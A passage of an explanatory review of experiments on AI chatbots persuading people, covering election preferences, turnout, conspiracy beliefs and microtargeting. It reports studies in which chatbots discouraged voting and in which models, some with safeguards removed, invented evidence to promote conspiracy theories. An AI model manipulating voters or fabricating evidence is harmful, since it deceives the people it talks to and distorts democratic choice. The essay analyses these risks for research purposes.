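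These figures compare people's answers before and after the conversation, so regression to the mean can distort them. Many participants started at or near 0 or 100, and any drift toward the middle makes opposed voters seem to move more and aligned voters seem to move less. Ceiling effects also hide any increase in support among aligned voters.

Comparing supporters of the same candidate who got different chatbots avoids the drift. In the American regression, this gap is about 3.7 points among people well on the Trump side of the scale and 2.1 points among people equally far on the Harris side (both one standard deviation from the average). So which chatbot people talked to did make more difference among Trump supporters.

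Harris supporters may have resisted more because the pro-Trump chatbot's claims were less accurate, rather than because they are more stubborn. Lin and colleagues had another AI model score the chatbots' claims for accuracy, after checking that its judgments agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Trump chatbot's claims scored about 22 points lower than the pro-Harris chatbot's. Lin and colleagues found no link between a conversation's accuracy and its persuasiveness, but they didn't vary accuracy at random, so the question remains open.

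### Did firm supporters resist more than weak ones?

Lin and colleagues tested whether the gap between the chatbots depended on a person's starting preference. In Canada and Poland they found no significant sign that it did. However, the test can't show that commitment gave no protection in those countries.

The preference scale runs from one candidate to the other, so it mixes the direction of commitment with its strength. A firm Harris supporter is at one end and a firm Trump supporter at the other, with weak supporters of both in the middle. The test, called an interaction, fits a straight line and checks whether the gap steadily grows or shrinks from one end to the other. Here are two invented electorates, each with equal numbers of people at four starting points:

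| Starting preference | 10 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap if firm supporters resist | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Gap if firmness makes no difference | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Commitment protects people strongly in the first electorate and not at all in the second, but both have a flat best-fit line and an average gap of 3 points. A flat line is therefore consistent with either strong protection or none. A sloping line, like the American one, shows only that people on one side moved more than people on the other.

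A proper test would use each person's distance from the middle of the scale, or a separate measure of partisan strength. Lin and colleagues asked people in the American survey how important their political beliefs were to their identity, which is closer to a measure of strength, but they did not use the answers in their main planned analysis.

### Strong opinions about psychedelics

The Massachusetts experiment comes closer to testing strength. In the week before the November 2024 election, Lin and colleagues surveyed 501 people about Ballot Question 4, a proposal to legalize and regulate psychedelic drugs, and divided them into three groups by their initial support on a scale from 0 to 100. Strong opponents talked either to a chatbot arguing for a yes vote or, as a neutral comparison, to one arguing that cats are better than dogs. Strong supporters talked either to a chatbot arguing for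 a no vote or to the one about cats. People in between talked to the yes chatbot or the no chatbot and had no neutral comparison.

| Initial support | People | Comparison | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 99 | Yes chatbot against cats | 14.8 points higher |
| 20 to 80 | 193 | Yes chatbot against no chatbot | 22.7 points higher |
| Above 80 | 209 | No chatbot against cats | 5.6 points lower |

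The middle group may look the most persuadable because its 22.7 points combine shifts in two opposite directions. If the yes and no chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved this group by about 11 points, which is less than strong opponents moved and more than strong supporters did. The two strong groups averaged about 10 points, so there is little sign that people with extreme views resisted more than moderates.

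The estimate for strong opponents is imprecise because it comes from only 99 people, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 6.0 to 23.7 points. Strong supporters moved less, but the difference between the two groups was no longer significant once Lin and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. They report this in the peer review file that *Nature* published with the study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), and they removed a sentence speculating about the difference.

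The chatbots seem to have changed what people thought about psychedelics rather than making them more agreeable in general. In all three groups, views on whether psychedelics should be legal moved about as much as support for the ballot measure, while views on cannabis did not reliably move. Still, someone can rate a proposal at 5 out of 100 without having thought about it for long, and few people regard psychedelic policy as part of their political identity. The Massachusetts results show that extreme opinions can move a long way in one conversation, but they are weaker evidence about opinions that rest on party loyalty.

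### Getting supporters to vote

The American chatbots also encouraged people who already favored their candidate to vote, and discouraged people who favored the rival from voting. Lin and colleagues gave the chatbots arguments for staying home, including that a single vote won't change the result and that abstaining can be a form of protest.

The chatbots seem to have encouraged their own candidate's supporters to vote without discouraging the other candidate's. Trump supporters who talked to Trump's chatbot rated their likelihood of voting 2.2 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than those who talked to Harris's. Among Harris supporters, the difference was 2.1 points in favor of Harris's chatbot. In both groups, people's stated likelihood of voting rose after they talked to their own side's chatbot and barely changed after they talked to the other side's.

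The effect was concentrated among people who weren't already certain to vote. The difference was 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters who had started below 100, and less than a point on both sides for those who had started at 100. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, the effect on action was also concentrated in one group, people who already supported the cause.

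The results elsewhere were weaker. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots encouraged aligned voters to turn out but didn't discourage opposed voters, so there was a smaller difference to detect. In Canada, neither chatbot had a reliable effect on its own candidate's supporters' likelihood of voting. Aligned voters who started below the median did rise by more than 5 points, but regression to the mean would produce that change, as well as the 1.2-point fall among Carney supporters who had been certain to vote before they talked to the pro-Carney chatbot.

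In Poland, the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot raised his supporters' likelihood of voting by 4.4 points compared with the pro-Nawrocki chatbot, while the pro-Nawrocki chatbot had no reliable effect on Nawrocki's own supporters. The Trzaskowski result may be due to chance, because it appeared under the chatbot's standard instructions but largely vanished under three other versions, including one that still gave the chatbot the voter's personal details.

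All of these figures measure what people said they would do. Lin and colleagues told the American participants about the persuasion before the election to avoid influencing its result, so the experiment can't show whether anyone voted differently.

### Facts mattered more than personalization

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues also changed how the chatbots argued. One version could not use facts or reasoning. In Poland, a second version had no information about the participant and was told not to adapt to what the person said, and a third had the participant's details but no advice on how to persuade. The table shows the gap between the two candidates' chatbots under each version.

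| Version | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Without facts | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Without personalization | – | 8.4 |
| Without advice on persuasion | – | 8.1 |

Without facts, the chatbots used stories and metaphors. One told a Canadian that Carney was like a captain steering a ship through rough water, then like a skilled gardener. The chatbots were much less persuasive this way. In the peer review file, Lin and colleagues argue that the result contradicts theories of motivated reasoning, which they take to predict that unwelcome facts will have little effect on committed people.

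The result counts against the strongest form of those theories, in which people shut out the other side's evidence. It also makes it less likely that participants were only being polite to the chatbot, since the version without facts was equally polite and made its goal equally clear. But the instructions for that version also banned counterevidence, critical thinking and every other appeal to reason. The experiment therefore shows that arguments persuade better than metaphors, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the facts in those arguments, and a chatbot can present a false claim as a fact. The result also doesn't rule out the milder motivated reasoning in Kim's experiments, where hostility weakened the effect of unwelcome arguments but didn't eliminate it.

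One Polish result looks like backfire. When a chatbot argued for Nawrocki without using facts, his supporters moved 3.3 points toward Trzaskowski. Lin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot caused this, but the figure is a before-and-after change among people who started on Nawrocki's side of the scale, and they could have drifted toward the middle anyway.

Removing personalization made no significant difference to preferences. The estimated loss was 1.6 points, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of nearly 3, so personalization may still have helped. The change also went beyond withholding a profile, because the chatbot could no longer respond to people's arguments. Other trials of personalization better separate the effect of using a profile from the effect of responding to arguments.

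Lin and colleagues also looked for traits that made people easier to persuade, using a causal forest, a method that tests many traits at once. In Canada the most important trait was trust in AI, and people with more trust moved further. In Poland it was age, and older people moved less. According to the peer review file, people who were more involved in politics moved less across the experiments. Gender, education and race made no clear difference. All of this was exploratory. The finding on involvement may be relevant to partisan commitment because involved people often have firmer loyalties, but they also tend to know more, and the analysis doesn't separate the two. Even the most involved participants, and those who trusted AI least, moved by a statistically significant amount.

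### Why did Americans move less?

The American gap was less than a third of the Canadian and Polish ones, partly because half the Americans discussed the candidates' personal qualities. But even in conversations about policy, the American gap was only 3.8 points, so the topic doesn't explain most of the difference.

People in the Massachusetts experiment moved a long way on psychedelics at around the same time, so Americans aren't simply hard to persuade. Something about the presidential race must have made the difference. Lin and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have sent a mixed message by telling opposed voters both that one candidate was better and that they shouldn't bother to vote. The researchers removed the second message in Canada and Poland, which could explain some of the gap, but no experiment has compared the two sets of instructions in the same election.

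They also suggest familiarity as an explanation. Trump had already been president for four years and was running for the third time, so a chatbot could tell voters little about him that they hadn't heard. Harris had become the Democratic candidate only weeks before the experiment began. Familiarity would also help explain why Trump supporters moved further toward Harris than Harris supporters moved toward Trump. If this is right, Americans may have moved less because they already had plenty of evidence, as good Bayesians would, and not because of loyalty.

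Lin and colleagues also mention the difference between two-party and multiparty elections, which seems to matter in their data. About nine in ten of the Americans said they would vote for Harris or Trump. In Poland, 926 of the 2,118 participants (44 percent) counted as Nawrocki supporters. Yet under the standard instructions, only about 13 percent of those who had talked to the chatbot arguing for his rival, Trzaskowski, and 20 percent of those who had talked to the one arguing for him, said they would vote for him in the first round. Many of the people counted as his supporters evidently just preferred him to Trzaskowski and planned to vote for somebody else. In one conversation, the chatbot told a voter interested in another candidate, Braun, that Nawrocki held similar views and had a better chance of acting on them. Winning over that voter is much easier than turning a loyal supporter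 against a candidate.

The Americans also had more settled preferences. A regression based mainly on people's initial preferences accounts for 94 percent of the variation in Americans' final preferences, compared with about 79 percent in Canada and Poland. This fits the idea that commitment protects people, because the most polarized electorate moved the least. But the three countries also differed in how well voters knew the candidates, how many parties they could choose from and what the chatbots had been told to do, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to commitment.

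### How long it lasted, and whether it would work in a campaign

Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,936 of the Americans again an average of 41 days later. They report that about a third of the initial change in candidate preference remained. They based this figure on whether people whose answers had shifted more just after the conversation were also further from their original answers at the follow-up.

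That method can show persistence where there is none. Suppose a Trump supporter who would normally answer 90 happens to answer 95 in the first survey, then gives the usual 90 both right after the conversation and six weeks later. The data would show a 5-point move toward Harris that lasted in full, though the conversation did nothing. Lin and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, but this doesn't fully remove the problem if those answers are noisy. They also tested the method on simulated data, but the simulated answers before and right after the conversation contained no such noise.

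It is safer to compare the two randomly assigned groups at the follow-up. By that measure, about a quarter of the original gap remained, less than 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When asked how they would vote, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to choose Harris, though this result was borderline after correction for multiple tests. There was no lasting difference in the share choosing Trump. The American effects may have lasted, but the evidence is thin. Lin and colleagues did no follow-up in Canada or Poland.

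A real campaign would also have trouble getting people to listen. Participants had agreed to take part, were being paid, and had to finish the conversation to complete the survey. Lin and colleagues also told them that the AI was neutral and nonjudgmental, which a campaign could not honestly say about its own chatbot. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters outside an experiment hear many competing messages and can ignore any source they like. Firm partisans may be especially likely to avoid a chatbot that supports the other side. If so, their commitment would protect them by keeping them out of the conversation, and an experiment that has everyone talk to a chatbot can't detect that protection. The weak results of the eight-week field experiment on stealth persuasion are another reason for caution.

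Chatbots have improved, however, since the 2024 and early 2025 models that Lin and colleagues used. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found, according to Vargiu and Nai, that persuasion rose by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's computing power, and that additional training for persuasion mattered even more. A current chatbot might therefore move voters further than the ones Lin and colleagues tested. These experiments don't show whether the extra movement would come from firm supporters or from people who were already wavering.

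## Which other beliefs and knowledge make a person easier or harder to move?

Two equally committed Democrats may differ in how closely they follow politics, how certain they are about an issue and how much they care about it. Attention to politics could matter a great deal with chatbots, because ordinary campaigns struggle to persuade people who ignore politics mainly by rarely reaching them, whereas a chatbot that gets them talking has already reached them.

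### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller's Receive-Accept-Sample model, published in 1992, is the most influential theory of how people form political opinions, according to *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005). In the model, people receive a message, accept or reject it, and later answer survey questions from whatever considerations come to mind. *Basic processes of "attitude change"* (Zaller, 1992) describes attitude change as a shift in the balance of positive and negative considerations that a person holds about an issue, rather than as a conversion.

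Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, gives the first two steps as an equation:

chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it after receiving it

Attention affects the two chances in opposite ways. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also know which arguments belong to which side, so they are better at rejecting the ones that conflict with their values. Here are invented figures for an unwelcome message:

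| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting | Chance of change in a campaign | Chance of change if everyone receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

In a campaign, people who pay a moderate amount of attention are the easiest to move. Inattentive people would accept most of what they heard but hear very little, while attentive people hear nearly everything and reject it.

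A conversation with a chatbot comes close to the last column, where everyone receives the message. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could stop after two turns and still keep their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The chance of receiving the message is not quite 1, because in Zaller's model a person must also understand it, though a chatbot can explain whatever the person doesn't follow. If everyone receives the message, the inattentive become the easiest to move. Their chance of changing rises from 16 to 80 percent, while the attentive go only from 9 to 10 percent.

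That prediction assumes, perhaps wrongly, that inattentive people accept arguments as readily in a conversation as in a campaign. In Zaller's model, they accept unwelcome arguments because they don't notice that the arguments conflict with their own side's views. A chatbot that openly argues for Kamala Harris makes the conflict obvious to any Trump supporter. If that lowered everyone's chance of accepting the argument to 0.1, attention would make no difference. The prediction should therefore hold best when a chatbot argues for a policy without saying which party favors it.

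### Do the inattentive move most?

Dobrzynska and Blais tested Zaller's model on the 1988 Canadian election, which was fought over a free trade agreement with the United States. As Zaller would expect, 65 percent of the most politically aware third of voters knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30 percent of the least aware third. They then looked only at voters who knew the parties' positions, which makes the test similar to a chatbot conversation with clear party labels. Among these voters, awareness made little difference to how much support for the agreement changed. Over the campaign, the estimated chance of supporting it among people inclined against it fell by 66 percentage points for the least aware and 55 for the most aware.

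Enns goes further and argues that only the proportion of messages on each side matters, not how many a person receives. Suppose two thirds of the messages about a candidate are favorable. An attentive voter who receives 27 messages and an inattentive one who receives 3 get the same two-to-one balance. This could explain why Enns found that the most and least informed Americans changed their views on the Vietnam War and defense spending at the same time and in the same direction.

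Enns was writing about news that reaches everybody, but in a private conversation the same arithmetic again makes inattentive voters easier to move. If a chatbot gives both voters ten unfavorable arguments, the favorable share falls to 18 of 37 (49 percent) for the attentive voter and 2 of 13 (15 percent) for the inattentive one. The inattentive voter needn't be gullible to move further, because the new arguments are most of what that voter has heard. Lin and colleagues' suggestion that Americans moved little because they already knew Trump well follows the same logic.

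The AI experiments don't clearly support the prediction. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a pre-planned test of whether people's political interest and the range of news they follow affect how much a model persuades them. Among 1,523 people, neither had a significant effect after correction for the number of tests. People with more political interest seemed to be persuaded more in one set of conversations and less in another, as would be expected by chance.

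Two exploratory results point in opposite directions. People who were more involved in politics moved less in Lin and colleagues' election experiments, but people who knew more about politics softened more after reading Velez and Liu's civil rebuttals. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* tested a different question and found that self-reported knowledge of the topic didn't change the effect of a warning about bias. Interest, involvement and self-reported knowledge are imperfect substitutes for a test of what people know, so these results don't settle whether Zaller's prediction holds for chatbots.

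Knowing a subject well may not help much either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI tried to change people's answers in physics, logic and probability. Experts in these subjects were no harder to persuade than other people, and in probability they may have been slightly easier. Being willing to think carefully about the arguments seemed to protect people more than expertise did. These subjects have correct answers and little to do with party loyalty, but the result is a reason not to assume that well-informed voters are safe.

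### Conspiracy theories as a hard case

Researchers have long used belief in conspiracy theories as the standard example of a conviction that evidence can't change. One common explanation is that these beliefs meet psychological needs, such as certainty or control, so people want to keep them whatever the facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too generic. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people may believe the same one for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal may not address the evidence that convinced them.

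The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo turned each answer into a one-sentence statement, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The 2,190 people who stayed in the study all started at 50 or above. Some then had three rounds of conversation with the AI, which was given their reasons and tried to talk them out of the belief. The others talked to it about a neutral topic. The conversations took about eight minutes.

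In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points (1.15 standard deviations) more in the persuasion group than in the control group. In the persuasion group, 27 percent finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group, so most of the people the AI had argued with still believed their theory, but with less confidence. In the second experiment, belief fell by 12.3 points (0.79 standard deviations) more in the persuasion group than in the control group.

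The change also lasted. When Costello and colleagues contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, their belief had not risen significantly. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points. The effect on Americans' candidate preferences in Lin and colleagues' study was much less durable.

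Belief in conspiracy theories with a partisan side also fell, by 10.6 points among people who had named fraud in the 2020 presidential election and by 11.8 points among those who had named a theory about COVID-19. Neither political orientation nor political extremism consistently changed the size of the effect, but trust in institutions did, with belief falling further among more trusting people.

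### Certainty protected people less than importance

Being more certain at the start gave people little protection. In the 2024 experiments, the effect of the conversations varied with initial belief but didn't steadily shrink as belief rose. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the conversations with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and found no significant difference in effect between more and less certain believers.

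*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested newer conspiracy beliefs, about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and the assassination of conservative activist Charlie Kirk. In both experiments, talking with the AI lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic. How strongly people believed at the start made no difference to the size of the drop in the Trump experiment. In the Kirk experiment, belief fell slightly more among stronger believers, though they also had more room to drop.

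A belief's importance to the person seems to offer more protection. In the 2024 experiments, the effect was smaller among people who said the theory mattered more to their view of the world. At the highest level of importance, it was 5.8 points, less than half the average in either experiment, though that estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). In *Just the Facts*, the effect was also smaller among people who rated their theory very or extremely important (9.8 points, compared with 14.7 among everyone else), but that difference could be due to chance.

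A person can be almost certain that the moon landing was faked but hardly ever think about it. Such a person would lose little by giving up the belief. The results fit Petty and colleagues' advice to measure the components of attitude strength separately, and suggest that a voter's confidence in an answer poorly predicts how easily an argument will change that answer.

In *Just the Facts*, people who reported more prior exposure to counterarguments moved about as far as people who reported less. Those who remembered the counterarguments as weaker moved less, by about 3.5 points for each standard deviation in remembered weakness. They may have heard worse arguments or been quicker to dismiss good ones. Costello and colleagues also reanalyzed the first 2024 experiment and found a larger effect among people who said they were willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence. But they measured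 this willingness about 12 days after the conversation, so some people may have described themselves as open-minded because they had changed their minds.

### Why the conversations worked

The 2026 experiments also tested which parts of the conversation mattered by removing them one at a time. The first, with 1,290 people, had no neutral conversation for comparison, so the figures below are before-and-after changes. In the second, belief fell by only 1.4 points in the neutral conversation, compared with 14.6 in the standard one, so regression to the mean explains little of the change.

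| First experiment: version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Shorter replies | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| No facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version, in which the AI couldn't use evidence, clearly did worse. The AI used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy instead, much like Lin and colleagues' fact-free chatbots. The other comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect, so warning people about the AI's goal may still have helped them resist a little.

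In the second experiment, a single message written for the individual kept an estimated 79 percent of the effect, so back-and-forth conversation was not essential either. Costello and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Boissin and others in which the conversations worked about equally well whether participants believed they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

### AI can also promote conspiracy theories

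If people change their minds because of evidence, a chatbot might be less persuasive when it argues for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They randomly assigned 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to an AI that argued either for or against it.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behavior rose from 49 to 99 percent after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. It fell to 10 percent after the researchers had the AI correct its false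 claims.

Corrections worked for most people. In the first experiment, they lowered average belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But the corrections came immediately after the conversation, and the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them. A voter deceived by a campaign's chatbot would probably not be corrected so quickly and fully.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in conspiracy belief to 4.6 points, partly because the AI sometimes refused to promote the theory or ended up arguing against it. The instruction hardly weakened its arguments against conspiracy theories. But in the first two experiments, belief still rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, because an AI can mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out the context.

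The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points.

People were more cautious about what they would say in public. The share willing to post in support of a conspiracy theory fell by about 24 percentage points after an AI argued against it, but rose by less than 9 points after Claude or Grok argued for it, and that rise could be due to chance. Someone may therefore come to believe a false claim without being ready to spread it.

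Political identification and conservatism were not reliably linked to how far people moved toward or away from believing a conspiracy theory. But all participants started out unsure, so the experiments can't show whether an AI could strengthen a firm believer's belief or win over a firm skeptic. The evidence that AI can promote belief in conspiracy theories comes from people without strong prior beliefs, while the evidence that it can reduce such belief also includes people who held it very strongly.

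### Reasons and group identity

Tailored rebuttals should work better against beliefs based on stated reasons than against beliefs based on belonging to a group, because a rebuttal has to address a specific reason. Suppose two people believe that an election was stolen, one because of a video that seemed to show fraud and the other because everyone they respect says so. An AI can address the first person's reason by explaining the video. The second person may accept the same explanation and keep the belief, since the video was never the reason for it.

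Several results fit this. Conspiracy believers moved much less when the AI couldn't use arguments, and most of those who moved said that facts and logic had persuaded them. Belief fell by as much when the statement they rated left out the evidence they had cited, so they were not just conceding one piece of evidence. Velez and Liu's group also found that arguments against people's central beliefs work best.

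The other half of the idea, that group identity protects a belief, has weaker support. In *Just the Facts*, people reported how many of their friends and family agreed with their conspiracy theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the AI still lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the control group. That is less than the 13.1 points in the whole sample, but the researchers found no reliable tendency for the effect to shrink as agreement rose.

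Friends can share a belief without it being part of their identity. They may all have seen the same video, and may not care if one of them stops believing it. The experiments also favored beliefs that come with reasons, because participants had to describe their theory and explain what made it convincing. People who hold a belief mainly out of loyalty may have little to write, or may give reasons that their belief doesn't much depend on.

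Party loyalty, unlike a claim about a stolen election, is not true or false. A Republican can stop believing the claim and still vote Republican. The American election experiment showed a similar separation between candidate preferences and feelings about the parties.

In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) argues that his 1992 model neglected attachments of this kind. Many voters judge politics by what it does for groups they belong to or dislike, and political leaders have trouble changing these views. By contrast, partisans seem to take many of their policy positions from their leaders. Among the best-informed quarter of registered voters in a 2008 survey, 84 percent of those who supported higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no restrictions on abortion, compared with 27 percent of those who did not support higher taxes. No obvious argument connects the two issues,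 so many of these people probably took both positions from their party.

Zaller also cites research by Gabriel Lenz, who found that partisans give such adopted opinions little weight when they vote. A chatbot could therefore talk a loyal Democrat out of the party's position on taxes without making that person less likely to vote for the party. Experiments that measure only policy opinions would count this as successful persuasion of a partisan.

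But people can have reasons for their loyalty to a group. A union member who supports a party because they think it is good for workers may listen to evidence that its candidate has voted against workers' interests. An AI that knew this could appeal to the member's loyalty to workers when arguing against the party. None of these experiments randomly assigned an AI to answer people's stated reasons in some conversations and appeal to their group's interests in others, so they can't show which approach would persuade a committed voter more.

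## Does tailoring a message to a person's politics turn commitment into a weakness?

An AI that knows why a union member supports a party has a better idea of which arguments might change that person's mind, so firm commitment could become a weakness. Researchers have tested tailoring mainly by giving an AI facts about people, such as their party, age and education, and these facts have usually made it little or no more persuasive. But such facts may be a poor guide to what a committed person cares about, and researchers have rarely checked whether firm partisans respond to tailoring differently from weak ones.

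### How a persuader could use a known commitment

One way to tailor a message to a person's politics is moral reframing, which means arguing for a position from values the listener already holds, so that they can agree without giving up any of those values. A chatbot promoting solar power might tell a conservative that it makes the country less dependent on foreign oil, and tell a liberal that it protects poor countries from climate change.

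A chatbot could also pick the issue on which a person disagrees with their own party. Suppose a loyal Democrat thinks the party is too strict on guns. A chatbot arguing for the Republican candidate could persuade this voter without changing any of their opinions, by keeping the conversation on guns so that the issue counts for more when the voter compares the candidates. Many strong partisans probably have a disagreement of this kind, since Bankert and Zingher found that few of them place themselves at the ideological extremes.

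Or the chatbot could respond to the reasons a person gives. If a voter supports a candidate because she will protect pensions, it can directly address the candidate's record on pensions. The results from Velez and Liu's group on central beliefs suggest this can work.

### What a profile adds to a conversation

Any chatbot that reads a person's replies can respond to their reasons without stored data. Most experiments on personalization in conversation therefore compare two chatbots that both adapt to what people say, only one of which also has a profile. If the profile makes little difference, it may be because voters revealed the same information in their first few messages. According to *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), language models can infer people's politics from what they write, so a chatbot may work out a voter's party without being told.

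A single written message can't adapt to replies, so experiments with such messages better isolate the value of a profile. But they leave out the kind of tailoring that a chatbot does best.

### When targeting pays

Microtargeting means choosing or writing different messages for different people on the basis of data about them. It pays only if different people respond best to different messages. Here are two invented messages, with the number of points by which each moves two equally large groups:

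| | Democrats | Republicans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets message A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyone gets message B | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Each group gets its better message | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Matching people to messages moves the average person 4 points, compared with 3 for the best single message. In general:

gain from targeting = average effect when each group gets its best message − average effect of the best single message

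Tailoring messages by party gains nothing if Democrats and Republicans respond alike. It also gains nothing if message A moves Democrats 4 points and Republicans 3, while message B moves them 2 and 1. Democrats are easier to persuade in that case, but message A works better for both parties. Tailoring helps only if the best message differs by party. That may be uncommon, because people on both sides often move by about the same amount in response to the same evidence.

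The gain also shrinks when one group is much larger or the persuader misjudges people's politics. If 90 percent of the audience are Democrats, sending everyone message A yields 3.8 points, so matching adds only 0.2. If the groups are equal but the persuader puts one person in four in the wrong group, matching yields 3.5 points instead of 4. If half the people are in the wrong group, it yields 3 points, the same as sending everyone one message.

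Commitment is a weakness only if tailoring adds more to a message's effect among strong partisans than among weak ones, so a large overall gain wouldn't be enough to show it. Suppose tailoring raised the effect from 3 to 4 points among weak partisans and from 1 to 3 among strong ones. Strong partisans would still be harder to move, but their commitment would protect them less than it did against the untailored message.

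### Tailored messages did no better than generic ones

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including their party, ideology and political engagement. Most then read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had just written for them using one to nine of those facts. Others read a generic message or one tailored to false facts, and a control group read nothing. Each message argued for one of four policy positions. The table shows how many points of support each kind of message added compared with the control group.

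| Issue | Generic message | Tailored to true facts | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The overall difference between the generic and tailored messages could be due to chance, but the generic ones did significantly better on China and NATO. No message had much effect on views of renewable energy, which most people already supported, so there may have been little room to increase support.

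Each additional fact about a person made the tailored messages an estimated 0.13 points more persuasive, an effect indistinguishable from zero. Knowing a person's party was no more useful than knowing any other fact. The effect of tailoring didn't differ significantly by party or political engagement, though the tailored messages moved people aged 46 and over more than younger people.

The messages tailored to false information about the reader help explain the result. On average they did 1.7 points worse than those tailored to true information, a difference that could be due to chance, but on NATO they did significantly worse. True information may therefore help GPT-4 somewhat, but telling it to write for a particular kind of person may have weakened its messages more than that information improved them. The false information may also have made messages worse than no information would have,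 in which case the comparison exaggerates the value of the true information.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have tailored its messages to stereotypes. They cite an evaluation of nine language models in which none accurately represented the opinions of 22 American demographic groups, and note that training a model on human feedback can lead it to treat the most common view in a group as everyone's view. A message written for a stereotypical strong Republican would then be poorly tailored to the many strong Republicans who hold different opinions.

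Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested more directly whether tailoring moves people who start out opposed. In two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on controversial topics in schools, GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view. (People with neutral views also took part.) It used one of four methods:

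- a generic message
- a message tailored to the person's demographic details, party and ideology
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change their minds

Compared with reading or chatting about board games, these methods generally moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither the tailored message nor the conversations clearly beat the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest method and had no clear effect on attitudes toward immigration. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so tailoring may still have a smaller benefit.

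In both kinds of conversation, GPT-4 had the person's profile and could respond to what the person said, yet it did no better than a generic message. However, the conversations lasted a few minutes at most. Argyle and colleagues also checked whether any method worked especially well on people who started out liberal, conservative or neutral, and found no significant differences. But they grouped people by their initial view, not by how firmly they held it, and some groups had only 50 to 90 people for each method.

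### The debate that seemed to show a large benefit

The best-known evidence for personalization comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on subjects such as school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

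The odds of ending up in closer agreement with the opponent were 81.2 percent higher against GPT-4 with the six facts than against a human without them. This figure combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the facts. Without any facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9 percent higher than a human's. Dividing one by the other gives the contribution of the facts:

1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49, or odds about 49 percent higher

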